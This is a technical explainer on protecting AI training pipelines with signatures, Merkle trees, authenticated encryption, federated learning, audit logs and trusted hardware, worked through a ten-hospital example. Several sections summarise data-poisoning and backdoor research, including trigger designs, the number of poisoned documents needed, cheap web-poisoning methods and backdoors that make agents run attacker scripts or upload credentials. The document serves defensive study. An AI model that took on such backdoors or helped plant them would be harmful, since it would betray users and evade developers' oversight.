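# Securing AI Training Pipelines with Encryption, Federated Learning and Audit Logs

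## Who can tamper with training, and which safeguard addresses what

Training gives an AI model its behaviour by feeding it large amounts of example data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The training pipeline is everything from collecting that data to releasing the model: cleaning and storing the data, the training run, the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Tampering means any unauthorised change to the data, code, weights or records along the way. Nobody can yet check a model's weights for sabotage the way a programmer can check ordinary software, by reading it line by line, so an attacker who changes the training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, as Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,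 points out.

Developers have three main families of safeguard: cryptography (encryption, hashes and signatures), federated learning, which leaves data with its owners, and audit logs, which expose later changes. People easily overestimate what each one does because "securing the data" has three meanings. Confidentiality concerns who can read the data, integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it, and trustworthiness of content concerns whether it was good to begin with. If a hospital encrypts, signs and logs a clinical note with an invented diagnosis, the note will be secret and unaltered, but the diagnosis will still be false.

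Official usage often blurs integrity and trustworthiness. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, adopts a definition of data integrity that covers both trust based on the data's origins and the narrower matter of unexpected changes in transit. The distinction matters because cryptography can show that a file hasn't changed, but not whether it was trustworthy to begin with.

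### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly build a different file that has the same hash. Someone who records a file's hash can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. This check fails if an intruder replaces both the file and the recorded hash, because the two will still match.

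A digital signature closes that gap. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key to produce a value that anyone with the matching public key can check. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved those exact bytes, but a keyholder can approve poisoned data without knowing it.

Encryption scrambles data so that only a keyholder can read it. Basic encryption does not always reveal changes to the encrypted data, so engineers prefer authenticated encryption, which adds a check value that makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted data. But ordinary training needs readable data, so the machine has to decrypt the files into memory, where whoever controls the machine may be able to access them.

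Federated learning restricts access differently, by keeping each participant's raw data in place. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only an update, the resulting change to the weights, to a server called the coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates and sends back the new model, and the cycle repeats. Keeping the raw data in place also means that nobody else can inspect it.

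An append-only log lets people add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. In a training pipeline, it might record who added each file, the file's hash, and which run produced each checkpoint, but it preserves false entries as well as true ones.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. Because a backdoored model behaves normally on all other inputs, routine testing can easily miss the backdoor.

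### What an attacker can change at each stage

Data collection is the stage most open to strangers, since developers scrape much of their data from the public web. The NSA and its partners describe two cheap methods of attack. Some image datasets are lists of links, and the domains behind the links can expire. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains and replaces the content the links point to, often for about $1,000 and in one case for as little as $60. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot captures the edit before volunteers can revert it. By one estimate, this could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia.

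Hashes help only against swapped files. If a curator publishes a hash for every linked file, later users can detect a swap and discard the file. A frontrunning edit is already in the snapshot when the curator computes the hash, so the hash can't reveal it. Pages that a crawler gathers without a curator have no original version to compare with.

During data cleaning, attackers can target the filters and labels. An attacker who learns how a filter works can create poisoned data that passes it, and one with access to the code can change the filter. In storage, an attacker can swap, add or delete files after someone approves them but before the training run reads them. During the run, an attacker might alter the training code, the settings, the order of the data or the weights in memory. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reported that a single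 compromised hardware component could let an attacker change model weights.

Crude edits to a checkpoint are fairly easy to catch. Banerjee notes that random noise in the weights makes the model's error jump sharply, which is clear when compared with the saved history of the run, though he would not be surprised if hurried developers skipped the comparison. Buyers of a third-party checkpoint have no such history to check. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints and datasets can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

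Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. With that access, the attacker can also study the filters and design poisoned examples to pass them. Defenders may not be able to detect the poison by reading the examples. Banerjee cites an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of plain numbers, and a second copy of the same base model picked up the preference after being trained on those numbers. At release, an attacker with access to the servers can bypass the training data and swap in different weights. To guard against this, defenders can regularly check the deployed weights against a signed reference hash.

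### How much poison an outsider needs

Researchers used to measure an attacker's reach as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. A tenth of a percent of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), more than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters by training models from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned documents.

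The experiment used models of four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one adjustable weight). Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Three repetitions of every combination produced 72 models.

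Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, and compared outputs with and without the trigger on 300 test excerpts. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

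The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success barely changed.

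The result is easy to overgeneralise. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, the largest model tested was small by commercial standards, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, also observes that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the dataset, rather than producing enough of them.

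In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script when a trigger appeared. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, the bulk text used in the first stage of training, and then put each model through clean post-training. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

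| Poison in pretraining | Model size | Trigger | Prompts on which the backdoor fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | Rare string or ordinary file path (4 billion: path only) | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 documents | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% (one run) |
| 0.1% of the corpus | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 0.1% of the corpus | 4 billion | Ordinary file path | 92.7% |

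The document counts in the two studies are not directly comparable. By their own totals, Hu and colleagues used documents of about 200 tokens, against an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so their 2,500 documents hold roughly as much text as the earlier 250. The results from Hu and colleagues also do not confirm that a constant number of documents is enough. With the rare string, 50,000 documents produced 20.8% success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model with a larger corpus, though each figure comes from a single run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

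For fine-tuning, there is stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to fire without its trigger, which makes it easy to notice.

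Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of poisoned examples that fails to install a backdoor on its own can install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They attribute this to the clean examples showing the model which feature separates the two kinds of example. An inspector who judges each example separately can therefore underestimate what the whole dataset will teach the model.

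### What the security agencies recommend

The fullest official advice on this is still the joint guidance published in May 2025 by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists ten practices, several of which directly concern tampering.

They want developers to sign the original version of every dataset, including fine-tuning and other post-training data, and anyone who later revises a dataset to sign the revision. They ask for quantum-resistant signature standards, which should produce signatures that a future quantum computer cannot forge. They also recommend encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing, with the AES-256 cipher as the usual standard.

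The agencies recommend keeping records in a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. Developers should verify the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database. The agencies acknowledge that developers sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only record.

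The guidance presents federated learning, like data masking, as a privacy technique rather than a defence against tampering. The agencies suggest combining it with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. They warn that such methods can require a lot of computing power.

Later experiments undercut the agencies' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them, provided the poisoned samples are few. Souly and colleagues, and Pallakonda and colleagues, found that extra clean data did little or nothing to stop a backdoor from installing, and Clarke and colleagues show that it can help a backdoor install. Screening data before use seems more promising, although the agencies themselves call filtering at web scale a best-effort endeavour. MLex's *Seven national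 cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantine and testing of data before full adoption among the additions to the revised Australian guidelines, which seven other countries' agencies co-signed in March 2026.

### Attackers and safeguards

The table below shows how each of the three safeguards performs against six kinds of attacker. "Prevents" means the safeguard blocks the attempt, "reveals" means a defender who checks will find it, and "misses" means the safeguard does neither. The entries assume defenders keep their signing keys safe and store the log where the attacker cannot rewrite it.

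| Attacker | Encryption, hashes and signatures | Federated learning | Append-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor, who plants poison in data the developer collects | Misses poison present at collection; reveals later swaps | Misses it | Misses the poison; helps trace its source afterwards |
| Storage intruder, who can write to the disks but has no keys | Prevents reading; reveals changes | Prevents access to all the data through one break-in; misses changes at the site the intruder enters | Reveals changes to files whose hashes it already holds |
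| Insider with valid keys | Misses changes the insider can sign | Prevents central staff from reading raw data; misses insiders at a participant | Reveals recorded actions; misses a harmful change that looks routine |
| Cloud operator, who controls the rented machine | Prevents reading in storage; misses access to decrypted data in memory | Prevents access to raw data if participants train on their own machines | Misses changes in memory that produce no entry |
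| Federated participant | Misses a harmful update sent under a valid signature | Prevents direct reading of others' data; misses harmful updates | Reveals who sent an update; misses whether it is harmful |
| Coordinator | Misses reading of updates it has to decrypt; reveals forged updates if participants sign theirs | Prevents direct access to raw data; misses changes to the combined model | Reveals inconsistent records if participants keep and compare copies |

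Federated learning prevents several kinds of access but reveals none of the attacks in the table. It also introduces two of the possible attackers, because it requires participants, who could send dishonest updates, and a coordinator to combine the updates. None of the three safeguards catches the outside contributor at the moment of attack, and this is the one attacker who needs no access to the developer's systems.

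### An example: ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals each hold 100,000 clinical notes, for a total of one million notes in 1,000 files of 1,000 notes each. They want to fine-tune a language model with one billion parameters, using each note three times.

The hospitals could pool their notes on a rented machine with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. The cloud operator, anyone who breaks into the shared storage and any employee with the keys could then attack the whole collection. Alternatively, each hospital could train on its own premises and send updates to a coordinator. No outside company would then hold the notes, but each hospital would have to trust nine others whose data it cannot see, and trust the coordinator to combine the updates honestly.

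An intruder who rewrites one file changes 0.1% of the notes and gets 1,000 poisoned examples, and the model trains on each of them three times. Pallakonda and colleagues saw their backdoor install regularly at about that number of examples. Their model was four times larger and learned a different task, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the hospitals should plan to detect a change to a single file out of the thousand.

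## Signing and encrypting the stored data

The ten hospitals can catch a change to one file in a thousand with ordinary tools, as long as they apply them in this order:

1. Hash each file as it arrives.
2. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every file beneath it.
3. Sign the top value, usually called the root.
4. Encrypt the files.
5. Store the keys somewhere other than the data.
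6. When a training run loads the data, check the signature, decrypt each file and check its contents against the root. Stop the run if anything fails.

The hashing comes first because a hash can only reveal changes made after it is computed. Hashing the readable file instead of the encrypted one also keeps the hash the same when the hospitals change their encryption keys. However, storage staff, who have no keys, can't check the files unless they keep a second list of hashes for the encrypted versions.

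### Building the tree

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. The hospitals put their 1,000 file hashes in a fixed order, join them in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 500 hashes. They repeat this to get 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, the root. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the leftover one moves up unchanged. If someone alters a letter in any file, that file's hash changes, and so does every hash computed from it, including the root.

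An auditor with the signed root can check whether file 412 belongs to the dataset. The hospitals send the file and its neighbouring hash from each level of the tree below the root. The auditor hashes the file, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each neighbour up the tree. After ten rounds, the result should equal the root. The proof takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, whereas with a plain list the auditor would need all 1,000 hashes, or 32,000 bytes.

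Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one item among *n* needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Ten hashes are enough for 1,024 items. To prove that a single note is one of the million, the hospitals can replace each file's hash with the root of a smaller tree over its 1,000 notes. The proof then needs ten hashes to reach the file's entry and ten more to reach the dataset's root, for a total of 20 hashes (640 bytes). A plain list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes.

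An attacker might pass off a joined pair of hashes as a file, so the program should add one prefix before hashing a file and a different one before hashing a pair. A proof contains the hash of a neighbouring note, and if that note is short and predictable, the recipient could hash guesses such as "HIV test: positive" until one matches. Mixing a long random value into each note before hashing prevents this, provided the hospitals keep the random values secret.

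The tree also reduces the space needed for signatures. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than the older kinds. Regenscheid (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a size of 2,420 bytes for a signature made with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main standard. Signing a million notes separately would add 2.4 gigabytes, quite possibly more than the notes take up. With a tree, the hospitals sign once, and anyone can check a single note with about 3 kilobytes of proof and signature.

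The signature should cover a short statement containing the root, the dataset's name, version number, date, number of files and previous root, so that a later reader can tell one valid version from another.

Hashing takes little compute. At one gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for one modern processor core, a 60-terabyte text collection would take about 17 hours on one core or ten minutes on a hundred. The program that loads the data should check the copy in memory that will be used for training. If it checks the file on disk and then reads it again, an intruder can swap the file between the two reads.

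### When a web address serves something else

Hashing data at intake makes later changes detectable, but web data may already have changed since the dataset's curator saw it. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this by buying expired domains that the dataset links to and changing their content. Curators publish links instead of images partly because of copyright and partly because the images take up so much space.

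Carlini and colleagues named the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the source of the $60 figure in the agencies' guidance. They calculated that $60 could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the 400 million or so images it lists.

Signing the list of addresses does not stop this attack, because the attacker changes the images without changing their addresses. The curator has to sign each address together with a hash of its image, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches its hash.

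Images also change for innocent reasons. A website may recompress its photographs, resize them or add a watermark, and each change alters the hash even if the picture looks the same to a person. Web pages are worse, because their adverts and dates change constantly. If a fifth of the 400 million images have changed innocently and an attacker controls 0.01%, a user who rejects every image with a changed hash will discard 80 million harmless images to remove 40,000 poisoned ones, or 2,000 for each. The losses grow as the list ages and are heaviest for sites that update often.

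Some curators might prefer perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. These would keep many of the harmless images in the dataset, but an attacker can design a different picture to match a given hash. Keeping a copy of the original images avoids the problem, if the curator can afford the storage and has the right to distribute them.

### Recording each cleaning step

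Developers rarely train on data exactly as it arrived. Cleaning changes the files, so they no longer match the intake root, and someone who tampered with the data could blame the mismatch on cleaning. Developers can address this by signing an entry for every step, recording the root before it, the root after it and the code that ran in between. The joint guidance led by the NSA likewise recommends documenting each lasting change to a data item and storing it as a new entry.

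For the hospitals, the entries might look like this:

| Step | Root before | What the entry records | Root after | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | 1,000,000 notes and the hospital each came from | A | Each hospital, for its own notes |
| Remove names | A | Hash of the script and its settings | B | Privacy team |
| Remove duplicates | B | Hash of the script; list of 40,000 dropped notes | C | Data engineer |
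| Correct labels | C | 312 changed labels, with reasons | D | Two clinicians |

An auditor first checks that each step starts from the root that the previous step ended with. For the two automated steps, the auditor can run the recorded script on the earlier version and check whether it produces the later root. This works only if the script gives the same output every time, so the team should also record software versions and any random seeds. Nobody can rerun the label corrections, because they depend on human judgement. An insider who wanted to hide 312 bad labels would probably choose that step, so it deserves the closest review.

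*Building Trust in AI*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs, describes a prototype that takes this approach. It hashes and signs the data, the preprocessing scripts and the transformation code, and checks the inputs of each step before the step runs. It records the histories using C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records to media files, and keeps a copy in a log. The prototype slowed the pipeline by 6–8%, counting logging and hardware attestation as well as signing.

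Spoczynski and colleagues list partial updates among the practical difficulties, since teams often change one component without rebuilding everything. A Merkle tree makes rehashing easy because, when one file in a thousand changes, the program recomputes only that file's hash and the ten above it. Deciding whether later steps need to run again is harder because the change may not matter, for example if a new note duplicates an old one.

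### What the signing standards cover

Signing is more developed for finished models than for their training data. The main format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. According to OpenSSF, the signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The signature file is separate, so signing a model doesn't require repackaging its weights. A plain list suits this purpose better than a hash tree because users normally load all of a model's files.

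Signers can sign a model with their organisation's own certificates, a simple key pair or Sigstore, an open-source service they can use so they don't have to guard a long-lived private key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The software signs the model, discards the private key and records the signature in a log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, a joint project with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Model Signing*, the tool's documentation, says that version 1.1.1 also works with hardware devices that hold keys.

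Users have to specify whose signature they expect. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models this way, tells users to verify them against a particular IBM email address. Without that step, an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement from their own account, and the signature would be valid. IBM also tells users to check that nobody has added or removed files. Sigstore's convenience shifts the risk to the email account, since an attacker who takes it over can sign as its owner. Because the public log shows who signed and when, hospitals may prefer the private version, which the format also allows.

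HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, two large sites for sharing models, are adopting the format. But Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures on stored model files do not cover where the training data came from. Two other formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's lineage but do not verify the description cryptographically.

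A team could still use the OpenSSF tool to sign a folder of training data, since hashing works the same way on any file. The signature would show that the folder had not changed since the team signed it. The team would have to keep its own signed entries to show where the files came from and how cleaning changed them.

### Flipping a label without the key

An intruder who can't read an encrypted file may still be able to change it to their advantage, for example when the file is encrypted in counter mode, a common way of using the AES cipher. The computer uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits called the keystream, then combines each bit of the file with one bit of the keystream by XOR, which gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the file.

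Suppose each clinical note ends with a label, "1" if the patient developed sepsis and "0" if not. Computers store the character "0" as 00110000 and "1" as 00110001, so only the last bit differs.

| Stage | Bits |
|---|---|
| Label "0" | 00110000 |
| Keystream | 10100110 |
| Encrypted label on the disk | 10010110 |
| Encrypted label after the intruder flips the last bit | 10010111 |
| Result of decryption with the same keystream | 00110001, which is "1" |

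The intruder needs neither the key nor the original label, because flipping the bit turns "0" into "1" and "1" into "0". They only need the label's position, which is easy to work out if every record has the same layout. They could reverse all 1,000 labels in one file, and the file would still decrypt without error and the notes would read normally.

Authenticated encryption is designed to stop this. AES-GCM, the most widely used kind, encrypts in counter mode and then computes a 128-bit tag. It derives a secret number *H* from the key and treats the encrypted file as a series of 128-bit blocks, *C₁* to *Cₙ*. Leaving aside any extra unencrypted information, the tag is

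*T = C₁·Hⁿ⁺¹ + C₂·Hⁿ + … + Cₙ·H² + L·H + M*

where *L* encodes the file's length and *M* is a secret mask that differs for each encryption. Addition here means XOR, and multiplication follows special rules that keep every result to 128 bits. If the intruder flips a bit in the first block, the correct tag changes by that bit's value times *Hⁿ⁺¹*. The intruder doesn't know *H*, so they can't work out the new tag, and the software refuses to decrypt the file. For a file of 2 megabytes, the chance that a forged tag passes is below one in 10³³.

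All of this depends on never reusing a nonce, the number that makes each encryption different, with the same key. If a programmer encrypts two files with the same key and nonce, an intruder who compares the encrypted files can learn about their contents and may be able to work out *H*, which would let them forge tags. The simplest precaution is to use a new key for every version of every file.

A correct tag also doesn't identify who wrote the file, because anyone with the key to decrypt a file can produce a valid tag for an altered file. An engineer who needs the key for training could change a label and encrypt the file again. The hospitals need the signed root to detect this change, and the engineer must not have the signing key.

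### Putting an old file back

An intruder can also do damage by replacing a file with an older version, which requires no forgery. Suppose the hospitals discover in March that file 412 contains 1,000 wrong labels, correct them and store the new version. An intruder who copied the old encrypted file in February can then put it back. AES-GCM accepts the old file because its tag was made with the real key and is still correct.

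AES-GCM can partly fix this. Its tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as the file's name and version number, so the software can reject a file whose details don't match what it requested. Checking against the new signed root also reveals the old file. But if the intruder restored the entire February dataset along with its February signature, everything would match, because the hospitals did sign that version.

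To catch this, the training run has to check the version against a record the intruder can't write to. That record could be a signed release form or an append-only log, which a later section covers. The table shows what each check adds.

| Change | AES-GCM tag | Current signed root | Signature with no expected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| One old file put back | Caught only if the tag covers the version | Caught | Caught if the current signature is still in place |
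| Whole old dataset and signature put back | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Change by someone with the encryption key | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| False note present at intake | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### What "end-to-end encryption" can mean

In a messaging app, end-to-end encryption means that only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company that carries it. The term is harder to apply to training because the trainer normally has to read the data.

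If the hospitals encrypt their notes on their own premises and the training machine decrypts them in its memory, the trainer can read the notes but the storage company and network operator can't. Hospitals that don't trust the trainer's staff can have the keys released only to hardware that has proved which software it is running, or consider methods for computing on encrypted data. Later sections cover both options.

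Ordinary cloud storage is often weaker than end-to-end encryption because the provider encrypts the disks but also holds the keys. This protects the data from a thief who steals a disk, but not from the provider's own staff. Anyone buying a service described as end-to-end encrypted should ask who holds the keys and on which machines the data will be readable.

### Looking after the keys

A common arrangement uses two layers of keys. Each file has its own key, and a master key encrypts the file keys. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them. For 1,000 files, the file keys take up only 32 kilobytes, so the hospitals can replace the master key without encrypting all the notes again. (If someone has already stolen the file keys, they do have to encrypt the notes again.)

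It also makes sense to separate permission to decrypt from permission to sign. Training jobs need to decrypt files but not sign datasets, the people who approve datasets need to sign them, and storage administrators need to do neither. An attacker who breaks into one account then gets at most one of the two permissions.

For the most sensitive steps, the hospitals can require two people. One way is to split a key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10. The secret is 7, and the hospitals choose a random slope of 5, giving the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. Three officers receive the points (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). Any two of them can calculate the line and find the secret at *x* = 0. An officer with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could meet *x* =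 0 at any value. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

Rebuilding the key is a weak point because it briefly puts the whole key on one machine. Many hardware modules avoid this by keeping the key inside and using it only after two officers approve. With either method, two approvals add little protection if both officers approve based on what the same screen shows. Before they release a dataset for training, each officer should compute the root on a separate machine and compare it with the signed root.

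Losing a key can do as much harm as having one stolen. If the hospitals lose the master key and every backup, they lose the stored notes, because nobody can break AES-256 to recover them. They can survive the loss of one share of the key if any two of three officers can act, but not if there are only two officers. Losing a signing key is less serious, because old signatures remain valid and the hospitals can announce a new key. A stolen signing key is much worse, because the thief can backdate new signatures. The hospitals would then need a record of signing dates kept by someone else to tell the real signatures from the forged ones.

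The NSA guidance lists cryptographic erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying its key, among the ways to clear a drive before reuse. If each hospital's notes have their own keys, this method can also delete the data of a hospital that leaves the project, including copies in backups, without a manual search. It does not remove what a model has already learned from the notes.

### What encrypted storage makes harder

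Good encryption produces different output for two identical notes, so a storage system can't detect duplicates. Some systems make this possible by deriving each key from the file's contents, so that identical files produce identical output. But then anyone who can guess a note can encrypt the guess and check whether it matches a stored file, and clinical notes are easier to guess because they contain many standard phrases.

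Search has a similar problem. A search index records which words occur where, so keeping it outside the encrypted area reveals much of what the encryption protects. If the index is kept inside, only people with keys can use it.

Encryption's main drawback for defending against poisoning is that the storage company's scanners can't inspect the files, and neither can an outside expert without a key. Checking a small sample may not be enough, because Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that become effective only alongside clean ones. The hospitals should therefore search for duplicates and suspicious notes before they encrypt the data for storage, and keep a controlled place where authorised people can decrypt it and check again. That place will need its own access records, because someone could copy the notes there.

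### Signatures that have to last for years

If a hospital uses its model for ten years, an investigator in 2036 may need to rely on a signature from 2026. That takes some planning, because the signature algorithm can become easier to break in the meantime.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing a program's code will not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.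 They had expected the move to take several more years.

Elliptic-curve signatures seem the most likely weak point, though nobody has confirmed this. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that from March 15, 2027 Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a popular elliptic-curve scheme. Google gave no reason. The decision matters for model signing because the model-signing tool is built on Sigstore's Python software, which used ECDSA P-256 as of 2025.

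*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, and that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. In October, NIST set out its own plan in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size. In December, NIST told Johnson that it would publish a faster schedule.

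The case for switching signature schemes is stronger than the phrase "no immediate threat" suggests, because someone who learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2030 can sign a poisoned dataset and date it 2026. An investigator who has only the signature won't be able to tell the forgery from a real one. An intruder can also copy encrypted files now and decrypt them later. AES-256 should hold up, but if the hospitals protected the AES keys with RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who breaks that protection can get the keys and decrypt the notes.

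In late November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is impractical at present, because even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break. But the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is riskier than the attack. NIST (2026)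 says it remains confident in its standards.

The hospitals can follow the group's advice with little overhead because they sign only one root per version. They could sign each root twice, once with the strongest version of ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard. Encryption Consulting's *The PQC Signature Selection Playbook* notes that SLH-DSA's security rests only on a hash function. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which would be a nuisance on every web connection but hardly matters once per dataset. The checking software must require both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme.

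Datasets with older signatures need new ones. The hospitals should check the data against the old root while they still trust the old signature, then sign the same root with the new schemes and have an outside party record the date. They don't have to rebuild the tree, because the companies' statement gives no reason to doubt SHA-256. It says NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards, SLH-DSA, can use SHA-256. If the hospitals wait until forgery is possible, they may put a new signature on a poisoned dataset.

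## Training inside hardware that keeps data encrypted

Once training begins, the machine's memory holds the decrypted notes. If the ten hospitals rent GPUs from a cloud company, the company's administrators can normally read and change that memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the memory inside it.

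For AI training, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine connected to one or more GPUs. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs under a hypervisor, a program that the cloud company controls and that can read all of the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has offered a matching confidential mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

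### From start-up to the release of the key

The hypervisor starts the virtual machine by loading a small start-up program. The processor hashes the program as it loads, which gives the first measurement. The start-up program then hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on up to the training program. Each hash goes into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

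*R*(new) = *H*( *R*(old) ‖ *H*(component) )

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. If an administrator puts an altered library in the image, the register holds a different value, and software that runs later cannot restore the expected one.

The GPU starts separately. It resets into confidential mode, checks its own firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip or device) and closes its memory to the rest of the machine. The driver inside the virtual machine then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU uses a key installed at the factory to show that it is genuine.

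So far the virtual machine holds no patient data. To get any, it has to satisfy a key server, which the hospitals run on their own premises. The key server sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and asks the processor for an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that states which software is running. The report includes the measurements, the firmware versions and a short field that the virtual machine fills with a hash of the random number and its new public key. The GPU signs a report of its own. The key server then makes these checks:

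| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The signatures trace back to the chip makers, who have not revoked the keys | Anyone could write a report |
| The report includes the new random number | The operator could reuse an old report |
| The report includes the virtual machine's public key | The operator could forward a genuine report and collect the data key on another machine |
| The measurements match the approved image | Any software could obtain the data |
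| The firmware is recent enough | A machine with known flaws would pass |
| Debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode | The operator could read memory with debugging tools, or the data could reach an unprotected GPU |

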